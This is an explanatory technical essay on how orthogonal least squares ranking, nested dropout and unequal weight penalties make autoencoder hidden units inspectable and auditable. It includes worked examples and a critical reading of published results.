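# How far ranking or selecting hidden units makes a neural network's latent code inspectable and auditable

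## Latent codes, and what it takes to inspect or audit one

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and then rebuilds the input from that list. Engineers use autoencoders to shrink data, remove noise, and look for structure in unlabelled measurements. People who study a network would like to be able to say what a given number in the code stands for. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they can, so researchers have developed several methods for ranking the numbers or selecting a few of them.

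The network consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder f maps an input x, a vector of m numbers (such as the pixels of an image), to a code z = f(x) of k numbers. The decoder g maps the code to a reconstruction x̂ = g(z), which has the same length as x. Each coordinate of z is a hidden unit, or unit for short, and its value on a given input is its activation. Fan (2017), in *Autoencoder Node Saliency*, describes the one-layer case, in which a unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed function such as the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

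Training adjusts the weights of both halves to minimize the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖² summed over the data, which is the whole objective in a plain autoencoder. The code is usually shorter than the input because a network with as many units as inputs can reach zero error by copying (Tyagi, Rane and Manry, 2023, *Automated Sizing and Training of Efficient Deep Autoencoders Using Second Order Algorithms*). A low error therefore shows that the code retains the information in the data, but not that anybody can read it.

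A unit is a part of the network, while a feature is a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent, such as the slant of a handwritten digit. A unit may or may not match a feature, but the literature often uses "feature" for both. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space, the dictionary elements of sparse autoencoders and the nodes of circuits among what researchers call features. The distinction matters because calling a unit a feature assumes that it matches a property of the input, which has to be shown.

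The reconstruction objective gives no reason to expect individual units to match individual attributes, although introductory accounts can make the match sound automatic. *Generative Models* (2026) states that the pressure to reconstruct through a bottleneck promotes codes in which different "dimensions or directions" correspond to different attributes, such as who is speaking and the emotional tone. This may well be true of directions, but dimensions are units, and the objective does not support the claim for them. With a linear decoder, a short piece of algebra shows why.

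### Why an ordinary code is arbitrary

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the classical linear way to compress data, and it produces a meaningful ranking. For data with mean zero, PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to it, and so on. The first k directions span what *A manifold learning perspective on representation learning* (2021) calls the principal subspace. If w1, …, wk are unit vectors along these directions, the code of a point x is the list of inner products zi = x·wi, and the reconstruction is z1w1 + … + zkwk. No linear map to k numbers and back has a smaller total squared error, as Plaut (2018) notes in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*. Each direction also has an eigenvalue, the variance along it, so the user can sort the directions and see how many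 are worth keeping. Fan observed that autoencoders have no counterpart to these eigenvalues.

An autoencoder without nonlinearities is very close to PCA. Its encoder is a matrix W1, its decoder is a matrix W2, and its reconstruction of x is W2W1x. Minimising the squared error finds the principal subspace but not the principal directions. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) explains that, for any invertible k × k matrix G, replacing W1 with GW1 and W2 with W2G⁻¹ leaves the product W2W1 unchanged. The error is therefore identical, even though every unit may have changed.

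Two units are enough to see it. The columns of the decoder are w1 and w2, and an input with the code (3, 1) comes out as 3w1 + w2. Now let the encoder output the sum and the difference of the two activations instead, so that the code becomes (4, 2), and give the decoder the columns (w1 + w2)/2 and (w1 − w2)/2. The reconstruction is

4(w1 + w2)/2 + 2(w1 − w2)/2 = (2w1 + 2w2) + (w1 − w2) = 3w1 + w2,

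exactly as before, and the same cancellation works for every other input. If the original units tracked the slant and the thickness of a pen stroke, the new ones track slant plus thickness and slant minus thickness, which nobody would have thought to name.

The mixing also affects rankings. Suppose w1 and w2 have length one and are at right angles, and the data consist of four inputs with the codes (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). In the original code, the term with w1 accounts for 90% of the squared size of the data and the term with w2 for 10%, so unit 1 clearly matters more. In the sum-and-difference code, each term accounts for exactly half, so the units tie even though the data and the reconstructions are the same.

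For a linear autoencoder, the family of equivalent codes is fully known. *PCAE* (2026) restates a 1989 result that an encoder and decoder are optimal if and only if they are the PCA solution with some invertible matrix inserted between them. All of these codes therefore give the same squared error, and when training minimizes only this error, the code a run ends up with depends on its starting weights.

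Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, describe an ideal code for faces, with one unit each for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. A rotation turns the first unit into 0.75 × angle + 0.25 × brightness + 0.61 × hair length, and the other two into similar blends. The rotated code reconstructs the faces just as well. They add that rotations do the same harm in nonlinear networks, where the decoder can compensate for more than linear mixing.

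Small changes to the objective can narrow the freedom to transform a code, sometimes unintentionally. Kunin and colleagues proved that the L2 penalty, a common penalty on large weights, rules out stretching and leaves only rotations and reflections. A singular value decomposition of the decoder then recovers the principal directions, though the units themselves can still be rotated by any amount. They took up the question after Plaut claimed that this recovery works for an ordinary linear autoencoder. Plaut's experiments did work, but their code included an L2 penalty, and Kunin and colleagues report that the theorem was retracted after they corresponded. Rolínek and colleagues describe a similar effect in variational autoencoders, which add random noise to each unit during training. The usual implementation makes the noise independent from unit to unit, probably for computational convenience,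 and that choice happens to penalise rotated codes.

Experiments with ordinary autoencoders turn out much as the algebra suggests. In *Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks*, Schreiber, Berry and Ahmed (2026) trained a linear autoencoder seven times on a stretched three-dimensional cloud of 10,000 points, for which the PCA directions are the right answer by construction. The first unit's pattern aligned reasonably well with the first PCA direction in two of the seven runs. They also trained a seven-unit convolutional autoencoder ten times on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 2, and found no consistent match between units with the same number in different runs.

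That last result could be mere reordering, which would be harmless. Their third data set suggests something worse. It consists of light spectra from a diamond during heating, and the autoencoder compressed each spectrum of 1,340 numbers into five units. In some runs units 1, 3 and 5 together accounted for 90% of the variance in temperature; in others it took units 2 and 4. No reordering turns three units into two. Yet a regression on all five units predicted the temperature about as well as the same regression on the rival network that Schreiber and colleagues were proposing. (They had an interest in the ordinary autoencoder doing badly, but here the result is against a difference in information and in favour of a difference in where it sits.)

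Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* that a linear classifier using the whole code can undo a rotation without losing information, but a classifier restricted to a few units may find its information spread over many. They saw a similar pattern when they trained the small language model Pythia-160M for five generations on its own output and fine-tuned a sparse autoencoder to keep up with it. Reconstruction and classifiers on the full code largely recovered, but classifiers on the top few units stayed worse. In a second model, Gemma-2-2B, the effect varied with the layer and the metric, so one has to check for the loss rather than assume it.

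### Ranking, ordering and selecting

Researchers have attacked the arbitrariness at three different points, and it helps to keep the operations apart.

Ranking trained units means scoring each one after training, without changing the network. The score can measure a unit's contribution to reconstruction, as the error reduction ratio of orthogonal least squares does, or its relation to labels. Fan uses labels. He divides a unit's activations into histogram bins, calculates the proportion of each class in every bin, and ranks the units by how closely these proportions resemble a clean separation of the classes. Probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, also rank units by what the units predict. Because all these methods leave the units unchanged, ranking by contribution can only produce a tie for the sum-and-difference code above.

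Training units into an order changes the objective so that the units are no longer interchangeable. Schreiber and colleagues require the decoder to rebuild the input from the first unit alone, then from the first two, and so on, and they sum the errors. Under this objective, the two codes in the example are no longer equally good. With the decoder columns unchanged, using only the first unit leaves 10% of the squared size unreconstructed in the original code and 50% in the mixed one.

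Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders select units separately for each input instead of putting them in a single order. Only a few units are active at a time, and which ones depends on the input. The mixing is a disadvantage here too, because it can make more units active. For example, an input with the code (3, 0) uses one unit, but after the change to sum and difference its code is (3, 3), which uses two. A unit can be inactive on nearly all the data and still matter for a particular input, so an inspector may learn rather little about it from a ranking over the whole data set.

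Ordering and sparsity both bias training toward some codes over others, but establishing whether a person can read the favored codes requires separate evidence.

### Five tests

A unit is inspectable if a person can describe its activity well enough to predict it on new inputs. A code is auditable if an outsider can repeat the ranking, test claims about units by ablation (setting a unit to zero or to its mean and measuring what changes), and state what the chosen units leave out.

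There is no accepted way to measure how inspectable or auditable a latent code is. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain of incompatible metrics, hand-picked examples and missing baselines. As a starting point for standardisation, they propose evaluating attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask instead that claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Individual teams set their own criteria. For instance, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) checks association, selectivity and causal relevance.

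Five tests cover most of this common ground: whether the description predicts the unit's activity, whether the ranking recurs across seeds, whether ablation has the claimed effect, whether the study reports the residual, and whether an ordinary autoencoder or a random baseline does worse. These are working criteria, not a published standard, and they have no agreed pass mark. Barez and colleagues concede that the thresholds in their own scheme may lack theoretical grounding.

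Testing a description requires new inputs, because it is easy to write one that fits the examples already examined. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that tracks "doctor" and a neuron that tracks "male" would behave identically on those data, so telling the two descriptions apart requires inputs from outside them. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much more accurately people predict the model's behaviour on unseen inputs when they have the explanation than when they don't. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) also worry that a different data set might have led to a different description of the same neuron, so they resample the data to see how far the description holds.

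Recurrence across seeds means that repeating the training with only the random seed changed produces the same units in about the same order. The units of the two runs have to be matched before they are compared, since their numbering can differ arbitrarily. Recurrence is related to readability but distinct from it. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structure, a unit's stability across seeds correlated at 0.51 with how well it recovered an annotated concept. The comparison covered 735 units, each the best match for some concept in some layer, and part of the correlation came from differences between types of concept. An outsider also has to be able to run the study. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability research by executing its code, found that failed runs and weak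 reproducibility remain common.

Ablating almost any group of units does some damage, so Barez and colleagues recommend also removing random groups of the same size for comparison, and checking that behaviours outside the claim stay intact. The neutrino study uses stricter controls, chosen to fire about as often as the units under test. Lee and colleagues describe three problems that can still arise: the same intervention shifts several behaviours at once, it works on one input but not on a similar one, or several different units affect the same behaviour.

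The residual is the part of the data that the chosen units fail to reconstruct. The usual measure is the squared error divided by the squared deviation of the data from their mean, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. If the code represents a larger model's activations, one can also replace those activations with the reconstruction and measure how much of the model's performance remains. An auditor needs to know the residual because even readable units give no information about the part of the data that no unit covers. A small residual may still contain something of interest. Gupte and colleagues cite earlier work that found structure in what sparse autoencoders leave out.

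The other results are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a high score may depend little on what the units learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions in which part of the network keeps its random starting weights throughout training. When a classifier was limited to five units, the partly frozen versions scored within 3–8% of the fully trained ones.

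## Ranking trained units by orthogonal least squares

Orthogonal least squares (OLS) ranks trained units by how much each one adds to the reconstruction of a target, given the units already ranked. In an autoencoder, the target is the input. OLS needs only a table of recorded activations, so it is a natural first method to try on a code whose units have no particular order.

Scoring each unit separately doesn't work, because units overlap. Suppose that on two inputs, unit 1 has activations h1 = (1, 0), unit 2 has h2 = (1, 1), and the target is t = (2, 1), with a squared size of 5. The multiple of h1 closest to the target is (2, 0), whose squared size is 4, so unit 1 has an explained share of 4/5 = 0.8. The closest multiple of h2 is (1.5, 1.5), which gives unit 2 a share of 0.9. These shares add up to 1.7, although two units together can explain at most 1, because both units are active on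 the first input and separate scores count the common part twice.

### The algorithm

Chen, Billings and Luo (1989), in *Orthogonal least squares methods and their application to non-linear system identification*, set out the procedure that later work on neural networks took over. Record k units on N inputs and arrange the activations in a matrix H with N rows and k columns, so that column hj holds the activations of unit j. The target t is a column of N numbers. Write ⟨a, b⟩ for the inner product of two columns, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In practice one subtracts the means first, or adds a constant column as an extra unit. Otherwise a unit that is simply always on gets credit for the average level of the target. (The small examples here skip this step to keep the numbers readable.)

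The first step scores each unit separately. For a unit with column h, the best multiplier is g = ⟨h, t⟩/⟨h, h⟩, and the share of t it explains is g²⟨h, h⟩/⟨t, t⟩. The unit with the largest share ranks first, and its column becomes w1.

The second step removes from each remaining column whatever it has in common with w1. The column h becomes h − αw1, where α = ⟨w1, h⟩/⟨w1, w1⟩, and the result is at right angles to w1. This is Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation. Only the stripped column competes for the second place. Later steps work the same way, except that they strip out the overlap with every column chosen so far:

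w = h − α1w1 − α2w2 − …

g = ⟨w, t⟩/⟨w, w⟩

error reduction ratio = g²⟨w, w⟩/⟨t, t⟩

The choice is greedy: at each step the algorithm takes the unit with the largest error reduction ratio and never revises an earlier choice.

In the two-unit example, unit 2 ranks first with 0.9. Subtracting half of h2 from h1 leaves (0.5, −0.5). This remainder has a multiplier of 1 and a squared size of 0.5, so unit 1 adds 0.5/5 = 0.1. If unit 1 were placed first instead, it would keep its 0.8, and unit 2, reduced to (0, 1), would add 0.2. The total is 1 in either order.

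Chen, Billings and Luo stop adding units when the unexplained part, 1 minus the sum of the ratios, falls below a tolerance ρ. Ideally ρ would match the proportion of the target that is noise, but this is seldom known in advance, and they acknowledge that finding a suitable value may take trial and error. They also offer a rule that penalizes each added unit. If the residual variance after M units is s², the algorithm stops where N log(s²) + 4M reaches its minimum, so a unit has to reduce the error enough to offset the 4 it adds to the total.

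The multipliers g apply to the stripped columns, so they must be converted into read-out weights θ for the original columns. The overlap coefficients α form a triangular matrix A with ones on its diagonal, and Aθ = g. The last row gives the weight of the last unit directly, and substituting backwards gives the others. In the example, the weight of unit 1 is 1, and the weight of unit 2 is 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. As a check, h1 + h2 = (2, 1).

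Both weights are 1 although the ratios are 0.9 and 0.1, so the size of a unit's read-out weight does not measure its share. The weights can also be very unstable when the columns are similar. Chen, Billings and Luo cite an example in which the columns are the powers of one variable up to the ninth, and an error of 10⁻¹⁰ in one inner product changes a weight by about 3.

### One ranking for many outputs

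An autoencoder has as many targets as its input has numbers. An image of 784 pixels would give 784 rankings, one for each pixel, with no obvious way to reconcile them. Chen, Grant and Cowan (1992), in *Orthogonal least-squares algorithm for training multioutput radial basis function networks*, get a single ranking by adding the contributions over all outputs. Let D be the matrix of targets, with N rows and one column for each of the m outputs, and let gi be the multiplier that fits w to output i. The ratio becomes

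error reduction ratio = (g1² + … + gm²)⟨w, w⟩ / trace(DᵀD).

The trace in the denominator is the sum of the squared entries of D. For reconstruction, D is the data set itself, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

The ranking adds up squares across outputs, so outputs with large variance dominate it. If two kinds of image differ only by a faint stroke in a few pixels, the unit that reconstructs the stroke can rank near the bottom. Rescaling the pixels would raise that unit's rank, but the ranking would then depend on the chosen scale.

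For the original four-input code from the previous section, OLS with the trace criterion gives the two units ratios of 0.9 and 0.1, regardless of which is chosen first, because their activation columns are orthogonal. In the sum-and-difference code, the columns are (4, 2, −2, −4) and (2, 4, −4, −2), and each explains 0.82 of the data on its own. Each accounted for only half with the decoder's own columns, but OLS refits the read-out, so a single unit can explain more. Whichever unit the algorithm chooses first is therefore assigned a ratio of 0.82, and the other is assigned the remaining 0.18.

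The units tie, but a reader can't tell from the finished table. Its ratios of 0.82 and 0.18 look like a decisive ranking, though the top unit may be first only because its column came first in the file. It would help to list the runner-up's ratio at every step too.

### Candidates that already had names

Chen, Billings and Luo were control engineers at Sheffield, where they had circulated the method in a 1988 research report with nearly the same title. They wanted to predict a machine's next output from earlier measurements. The candidates were products of past inputs and outputs. Ten past values of each, with products of up to three factors, give 1,771 candidates. In their experience, about ten were usually enough. They credit Korenberg with an orthogonal algorithm in 1985 and describe a method that Desrochers and Mohseni published in 1984 as theoretically equivalent to one of their own.

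In one test, they generated data from a known equation with five terms plus fresh noise and gave the algorithm 28 candidate terms. It selected exactly the right five, with ratios of about 0.670, 0.287, 0.009, 0.007 and 0.002. Two of the five involved past noise, which nobody can measure, so the algorithm had to estimate it over several passes. Finding a term that explains only 0.2% of the output this way is impressive, and it shows that OLS can recover true structure when the true terms are among the candidates.

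*Orthogonal least squares learning algorithm for radial basis function networks* (Chen, Cowan and Grant, 1991) brought the method to neural networks. A radial basis function network has one hidden layer, and each unit's activation depends only on the distance between the input and a fixed point, its centre. People often picked the centres at random from the training data. Chen, Cowan and Grant instead treated the data points as candidates and added them one by one, each time choosing the centre that most increased the explained variance. The later many-output version selected 50 units from about 1,000 candidates to predict a simulated pair of signals. On 1,000 new samples, its error variance was about 0.011 for each signal, close to the minimum of 0.010 set by the noise in the data.

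These results are good evidence that OLS picks compact sets of units that predict well. They are weaker evidence that ranking makes units easier to inspect, because the candidates already had clear meanings before they were ranked, such as "the input one step ago" or "closeness to this training example". The hidden units of an autoencoder come without such descriptions, and OLS does not supply them.

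### What the shares guarantee

The stripped columns are at right angles to each other and to the residual e, so Pythagoras' theorem applies:

⟨t, t⟩ = g1²⟨w1, w1⟩ + g2²⟨w2, w2⟩ + … + ⟨e, e⟩.

Dividing by ⟨t, t⟩ shows that the error reduction ratios, none of which is negative, and the residual share add up to 1. The ratios for a set of units sum to the share of ⟨t, t⟩ that an ordinary regression on the same units would explain, so the sum doesn't depend on the order in which the units entered.

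The total doesn't depend on mixing either. The original code and the sum-and-difference code both reach 1, the first as 0.9 + 0.1 and the second as 0.82 + 0.18. This is a little awkward for inspecting individual units, since the quantity OLS determines uniquely is a property of the whole set.

All of this assumes that the activations are fixed and that a linear read-out is refitted for each set of units. Many autoencoders decode through further nonlinear layers, and for those the ratios describe a linear decoder fitted to compute them rather than the network's own decoder.

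Even where the network's own decoder is linear, a unit's ratio doesn't measure the damage from ablating it. In the two-unit example, unit 2 has a ratio of 0.9. Setting it to zero while unit 1 keeps its weight of 1 leaves an error of (1, 1), which is 0.4 of the target. Refitting unit 1's weight reduces the loss to 0.2. All three numbers are correct, so anyone who publishes one needs to state which it is.

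OLS suits auditing because an outsider with the same activations, target and tie-breaking rule will get the same list, and the same calculation gives the residual. Rounding error could in principle change the list, but Chen, Billings and Luo tried three orthogonalisation methods, and all three selected the same terms in both of their examples. However, this repeatability applies only to a single trained network. Retraining with another seed produces a new matrix H, and the algebra does not relate the new list to the old one.

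### Where the greedy order misleads

Choosing the best unit at each step may not produce the best set. Suppose the target is (1, 1, 0) and three units have the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The first two each explain 0.5 of the target's squared length, and together they reconstruct it exactly. The third explains 0.67 on its own, so the greedy algorithm picks it first. Either of the others then adds only 0.08, for a total of 0.75 compared with 1.00 for the first two units.

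Chen, Chng and Alkadhimi (1996) acknowledge in *Regularized orthogonal least squares algorithm for constructing radial basis function networks* that forward selection is suboptimal. Guaranteeing the best subset would require testing all of them, and there are about 10 billion ways to choose ten units from fifty. Chen et al. consider the greedy result good enough for many practical applications, which seems right for prediction. It is a bigger problem for inspection, because two sets of different units can explain nearly the same share of the desired output, and people who read different sets may interpret the network differently.

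If the algorithm in this example goes on to choose the remaining unit, that unit adds 0.25, three times as much as the second did. A later choice can add more than an earlier one because a term can become more useful once the algorithm has chosen something that it complements. This also happened when Chen, Billings and Luo used real data to model the liquid level in a tank with 12 terms out of 84 candidates. The tenth term added about two and a half times as much as the eighth.

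In an extreme case, a unit that explains none of the target alone can be essential when combined with another. Suppose the target is (1, 0), unit 1 has activations (1, 1) and unit 2 has (0, 1). Unit 2 is orthogonal to the target, so its share alone is zero. After unit 1 it adds 0.5, because subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 gives the target exactly. An inspector who looks for a resemblance between unit 2 and the target won't find any, even though its ratio is as large as that of unit 1.

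A low position is just as easy to misread. If two units are copies of each other, the first one chosen takes the whole share and the other gets zero. Chen, Grant and Cowan skip any candidate whose column is shorter than a small threshold once its overlap with the chosen units is removed. This avoids the meaningless weights that come from dividing by a number close to zero, but it also leaves irrelevant and redundant units mixed together at the bottom of the list. Anyone looking for the units that respond to some feature needs the redundant ones too, and the ratios alone aren't enough to tell them apart from the irrelevant ones. Listing each unit's share when scored alone next to its ratio would help, because a copy has a large share alone and no ratio.

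There is also ordinary overfitting. Chen, Chng and Alkadhimi drew 100 points from a sine curve, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, and found that plain OLS produced a curve that visibly followed the noise. Their remedy is a penalty λ on large multipliers, which changes the calculation to

g = ⟨w, t⟩/(⟨w, w⟩ + λ)

regularised ratio = g²(⟨w, w⟩ + λ)/⟨t, t⟩.

With λ = 1 the fitted curve was much better. For a second data set, the yearly record of sunspots, a suitable λ was about 10 million, so there is no default value. Overfitting is probably a smaller worry for an autoencoder with a few hundred units and tens of thousands of images. Still, anyone who quotes the ratios as facts about the code should recompute the explained share on inputs not used in the ranking. The individual ratios won't add up exactly on those inputs, because columns that are orthogonal on one sample are usually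 not quite orthogonal on another.

### Pruning stacked autoencoders

Tyagi and colleagues apply OLS to deep autoencoders. They train one autoencoder, discard its decoder, use its hidden activations as the input to the next, and put a classifier on top. They use OLS to solve for the output weights, prune hidden units, and help decide how many units a layer should have. After each pass over the training data, they smooth the curve of validation error against the number of units, prune the network temporarily, and save the best version. *Optimizing Performance of Feedforward and Convolutional Neural Networks through Dynamic Activation Functions* (2023) gives nearly the same description of OLS and lists pruning inputs as another use.

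On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the hidden layers shrank from 400, 400 and 300 units to 187, 201 and 243, a total reduction of 43%, and the test error went down. Tyagi and colleagues report the following results for all six data sets.

| Data set | Hidden layers before | Hidden layers after | Test error before (%) | Test error after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gongtrn (geometric shapes) | 200-200-200 | 151-172 | 6.11 | 4.85 |
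| Comf18 (image textures) | 300-300-200 | 168-190 | 11.78 | 13.67 |
| MNIST (digits) | 400-400-300 | 187-201-243 | 4.90 | 3.61 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 500-500-500 | 387-424-428 | 2.84 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 500-500-500 | 358-462-442 | 6.85 | 4.87 |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 4000-1000-500-300 | 3416-880-488 | 26.14 | 25.87 |

Error falls for five of the six networks and rises for one. Tyagi and colleagues also choose the number of layers, adding layers until a linear classifier on the newest one stops improving, so the comparison doesn't test pruning alone. Three of the six networks lost a layer. The table also has no row for networks pruned at random to the same size, so the gains might come from smaller networks overfitting less, regardless of which units are removed.

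Two of the reported results are inconsistent. For Comf18, the error after pruning is 13.6714 in one table and 3.6714 in another. The larger value is more plausible, since the competing methods in the second table all have errors between 14 and 18, and a lost digit would explain the discrepancy. For MNIST, 3.6124 is listed for the pruned network with three hidden layers in one place and for a network with two layers of 200 units in another. These inconsistencies don't show that pruning failed, but they make the exact improvements hard to rely on.

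Their more interesting finding for inspection is that the units were almost linear functions of the input. They tested this on MNIST in two ways. First, they fitted a linear map from the pixels to the activations of the last hidden layer and fed its output to the classifier in place of the real activations. The error rose from 3.61% to 3.82% with their own autoencoder, and from 1.62% to 1.99% with a sparse one (an older kind, with a penalty on average activation). With a denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild inputs from corrupted copies, it rose from 1.29% to 2.07%. Tyagi and colleagues call the results very similar. That is fair for the first two, but the relative increase of about 60% in the third suggests that the small nonlinear part of the activations helped the classifier.

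The other test measured R², the proportion of a unit's variance that a linear function of the input accounts for. Eight of the nine averages lie between 0.99 and 1, so a linear function accounts for almost all of the variance in those cases. The ninth, for the second layer of the paper's own network, is given as 3.8247, but R² cannot exceed 1. The same digits appear in the preceding table as an error percentage, so this is presumably a copying mistake.

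They also give a reason to expect linearity. Suppose a linear decoder reconstructs the input x perfectly from a code z, so that x = Wz. If the columns of W are independent, then z = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀx, which is linear in x whatever the encoder's internal structure. Real reconstructions are not perfect, and the argument doesn't carry over to a nonlinear decoder, but its conclusion fits the measurements for the networks that Tyagi and colleagues trained.

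Near-linearity undermines the ranking because it brings back the mixing problem of linear autoencoders. Tyagi and colleagues point out that pruning a unit from such a mixture is not the same as deleting a PCA direction. The 187 surviving units in the first MNIST layer are therefore a selection from an arbitrary mixture. They may cover the data efficiently, but another run could have given OLS different units to choose from. If the units really are almost linear, PCA on the pixels would give an inspector a more principled order with less effort.

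Tyagi and colleagues wanted small, accurate networks, and they measured size and classification error. They didn't test whether anyone could describe the surviving units, or whether the same ones would survive in a second run. Classification error doesn't even test how well the method ranks units for reconstruction, because a unit can matter a great deal for reconstruction and very little for telling digits apart. Fan's class-label ranking avoids this mismatch, but it doesn't measure a unit's value for reconstruction.

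No published study appears to have tested whether people can read the units OLS ranks highest in an autoencoder more easily than the rest. The nearest later work, by Schreiber and colleagues, builds the order into the training instead of using OLS.

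## Training units into an order of importance

OLS can only rank the units that training has already produced. Changing the training objective can determine which units the network learns. For linear networks, several modified objectives provably single out the PCA directions, in order.

Plain linear training can't put units in order of importance because its error depends only on the subspace that all the units span together. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, made the error depend on the individual units as well. Ordinary dropout switches off units at random during training, each independently of the others. Nested dropout draws a number b between 1 and k, the number of units, and switches off every unit after b. Unit 1 is therefore always on, and whenever unit 5 is on, so are units 1 to 4.

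Let Eb be the squared reconstruction error when the decoder receives only the first b units, and let p(b) be the probability of drawing b. On average, training then minimizes

p(1)E1 + p(2)E2 + … + p(k)Ek.

An ordinary autoencoder is the special case p(k) = 1. A full ordering requires every p(b) to be above zero. If training never cuts the code right after unit b, units b and b + 1 are always kept or dropped together, which gives no basis for ordering them.

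In the four-input example, this objective favours the original code over the sum-and-difference code, which loses more when only unit 1 is on.

### Why the optimum is the ordered PCA basis

Suppose the encoder and decoder are linear, the data have mean zero, and no two eigenvalues are equal. For every b, the first b principal directions give the smallest possible Eb, so PCA minimizes all k terms at once. Since each term has a positive weight, any code that minimizes the weighted sum must also minimize every term, including Ek. With all its units on, the optimal ordered code therefore reconstructs the data as well as an ordinary linear autoencoder does.

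The same fact determines the individual units. Say that unit j has the activation x·aj and the decoder column dj, so that it contributes (x·aj)dj to the reconstruction, and let u1, u2, … be unit vectors along the principal directions. An optimal reconstruction from b units is (x·u1)u1 + … + (x·ub)ub, and an optimal one from b − 1 units is the same sum without its last term. Subtracting one from the other leaves

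(x·ab)db = (x·ub)ub

for every input x. The column db must therefore be a multiple of ub, and ab must be ub divided by that multiple. The only remaining freedom is one of scale, such as halving a unit's activation and doubling its decoder column.

Rippel and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring the decoder columns to be orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. They conclude that the optimum is unique. They say the condition fixes rotations as well as scale, but the subtraction shows that no rotations are left to fix when the eigenvalues differ. The optimum is also not strictly unique, because flipping the sign of both a unit's activation and its column changes nothing, and two units with equal eigenvalues can still rotate freely. According to Rippel and colleagues, the proofs also cover an encoder that ends in a sigmoid, but the decoder has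 to be linear.

### Unequal penalties and slow convergence

Kunin and colleagues showed that an equal penalty on all weights leaves the units free to rotate. In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) make the penalties unequal by multiplying the squared weights into and out of unit i by λi, with λ1 < λ2 < … < λk.

Unequal penalties put the units in order because the total loss is lowest when the heaviest penalties fall on the directions with the least variance. A unit with penalty λ that encodes a direction of variance σ² contributes 2λ − λ²/σ² to the loss, with its weights at their best size. In the four-input example, the variances are 9 and 1. With penalties of 0.1 and 0.5, the total is 0.95 if the heavier penalty falls on the direction with variance 1, and 1.16 if it falls on the other.

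Bao and colleagues prove that the global minima are exactly the ordered principal directions, up to sign, and that no other local minima exist. The theorem assumes that the k largest variances are distinct and that λk is smaller than the smallest of them. Unlike nested dropout, the method loses accuracy even at the optimum, because it multiplies the reconstruction along each direction by 1 − λ/σ². In the example, the penalty of 0.5 halves the second unit's contribution.

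Training here can take very long to reach a minimum, and a theorem about minima doesn't cover training time. Bao and colleagues observed two phases. The network first finds the principal subspace quickly, and the reconstruction error drops. The units then rotate slowly toward the principal directions along an almost flat valley of the loss.

They found the same problem with nested dropout. To analyse it without random noise, they replaced the random draw of b with the weighted sum of all k errors, which they call deterministic nested dropout. They showed that its condition number, the ratio of the steepest to the flattest curvature at the optimum, is at least 8(k − 1)², which is 648 for ten units and 78,408 for a hundred. Gradient descent needs steps small enough for the steepest direction, so a large ratio means slow progress along the flattest. These figures are for the optimistic case,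 in which somebody chose the probabilities p(b) knowing the eigenvalues.

The square comes from multiplying a probability by an eigenvalue gap. Rotating units b and b + 1 into each other changes only Eb, because every other prefix of the code contains both units or neither, so the loss rises in proportion to p(b) times the gap between the two eigenvalues. The probabilities add up to 1, and the gaps add up to the difference between the largest and the smallest eigenvalue. As k grows, the typical probability and the typical gap therefore both shrink like 1/k, and at least one of the products has to shrink like 1/k². This also means that rotating two units of nearly equal importance into each other barely raises the loss.

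Bao and colleagues confirmed the slowdown on synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions. With large codes, neither objective brought the units even moderately close to the principal directions within 50,000 passes over the data. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, helped but didn't remove the problem. Adding a small rotation of the code to each training step, chosen to leave the reconstruction unchanged, was more effective. In the linear case, one can also compute the ordered solution easily by applying a singular value decomposition after training, so the difficulty comes from using gradient descent on these particular objectives.

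The training and validation losses hardly show any of this, which is worrying for an audit. A flat loss curve is no evidence that the order of the units has settled.

### Ordering units in deep networks

The proof fails at its first step when the decoder is flexible and nonlinear, because the best one-unit code need not be part of the best two-unit code. Researchers have still used the same objectives in deep networks, with the linear results as motivation and experiments as evidence. Matryoshka and Ordered sparse autoencoders apply the idea to sparse codes.

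Rippel and colleagues found late units hard to train because they were so rarely on. In one network with 100 units, each p(b) was 10% smaller than the one before, so the last unit was on in only about 3 of every 100,000 draws. They therefore froze each unit once it had converged and concentrated on the later ones. With this change, the units' weight patterns became finer from the first unit to the last. They also trained deep autoencoders on about 79 million tiny colour images and used the codes for fast image search. Image search, like the image compression they tried with a shallower network, needs ordered units but doesn't need readable ones.

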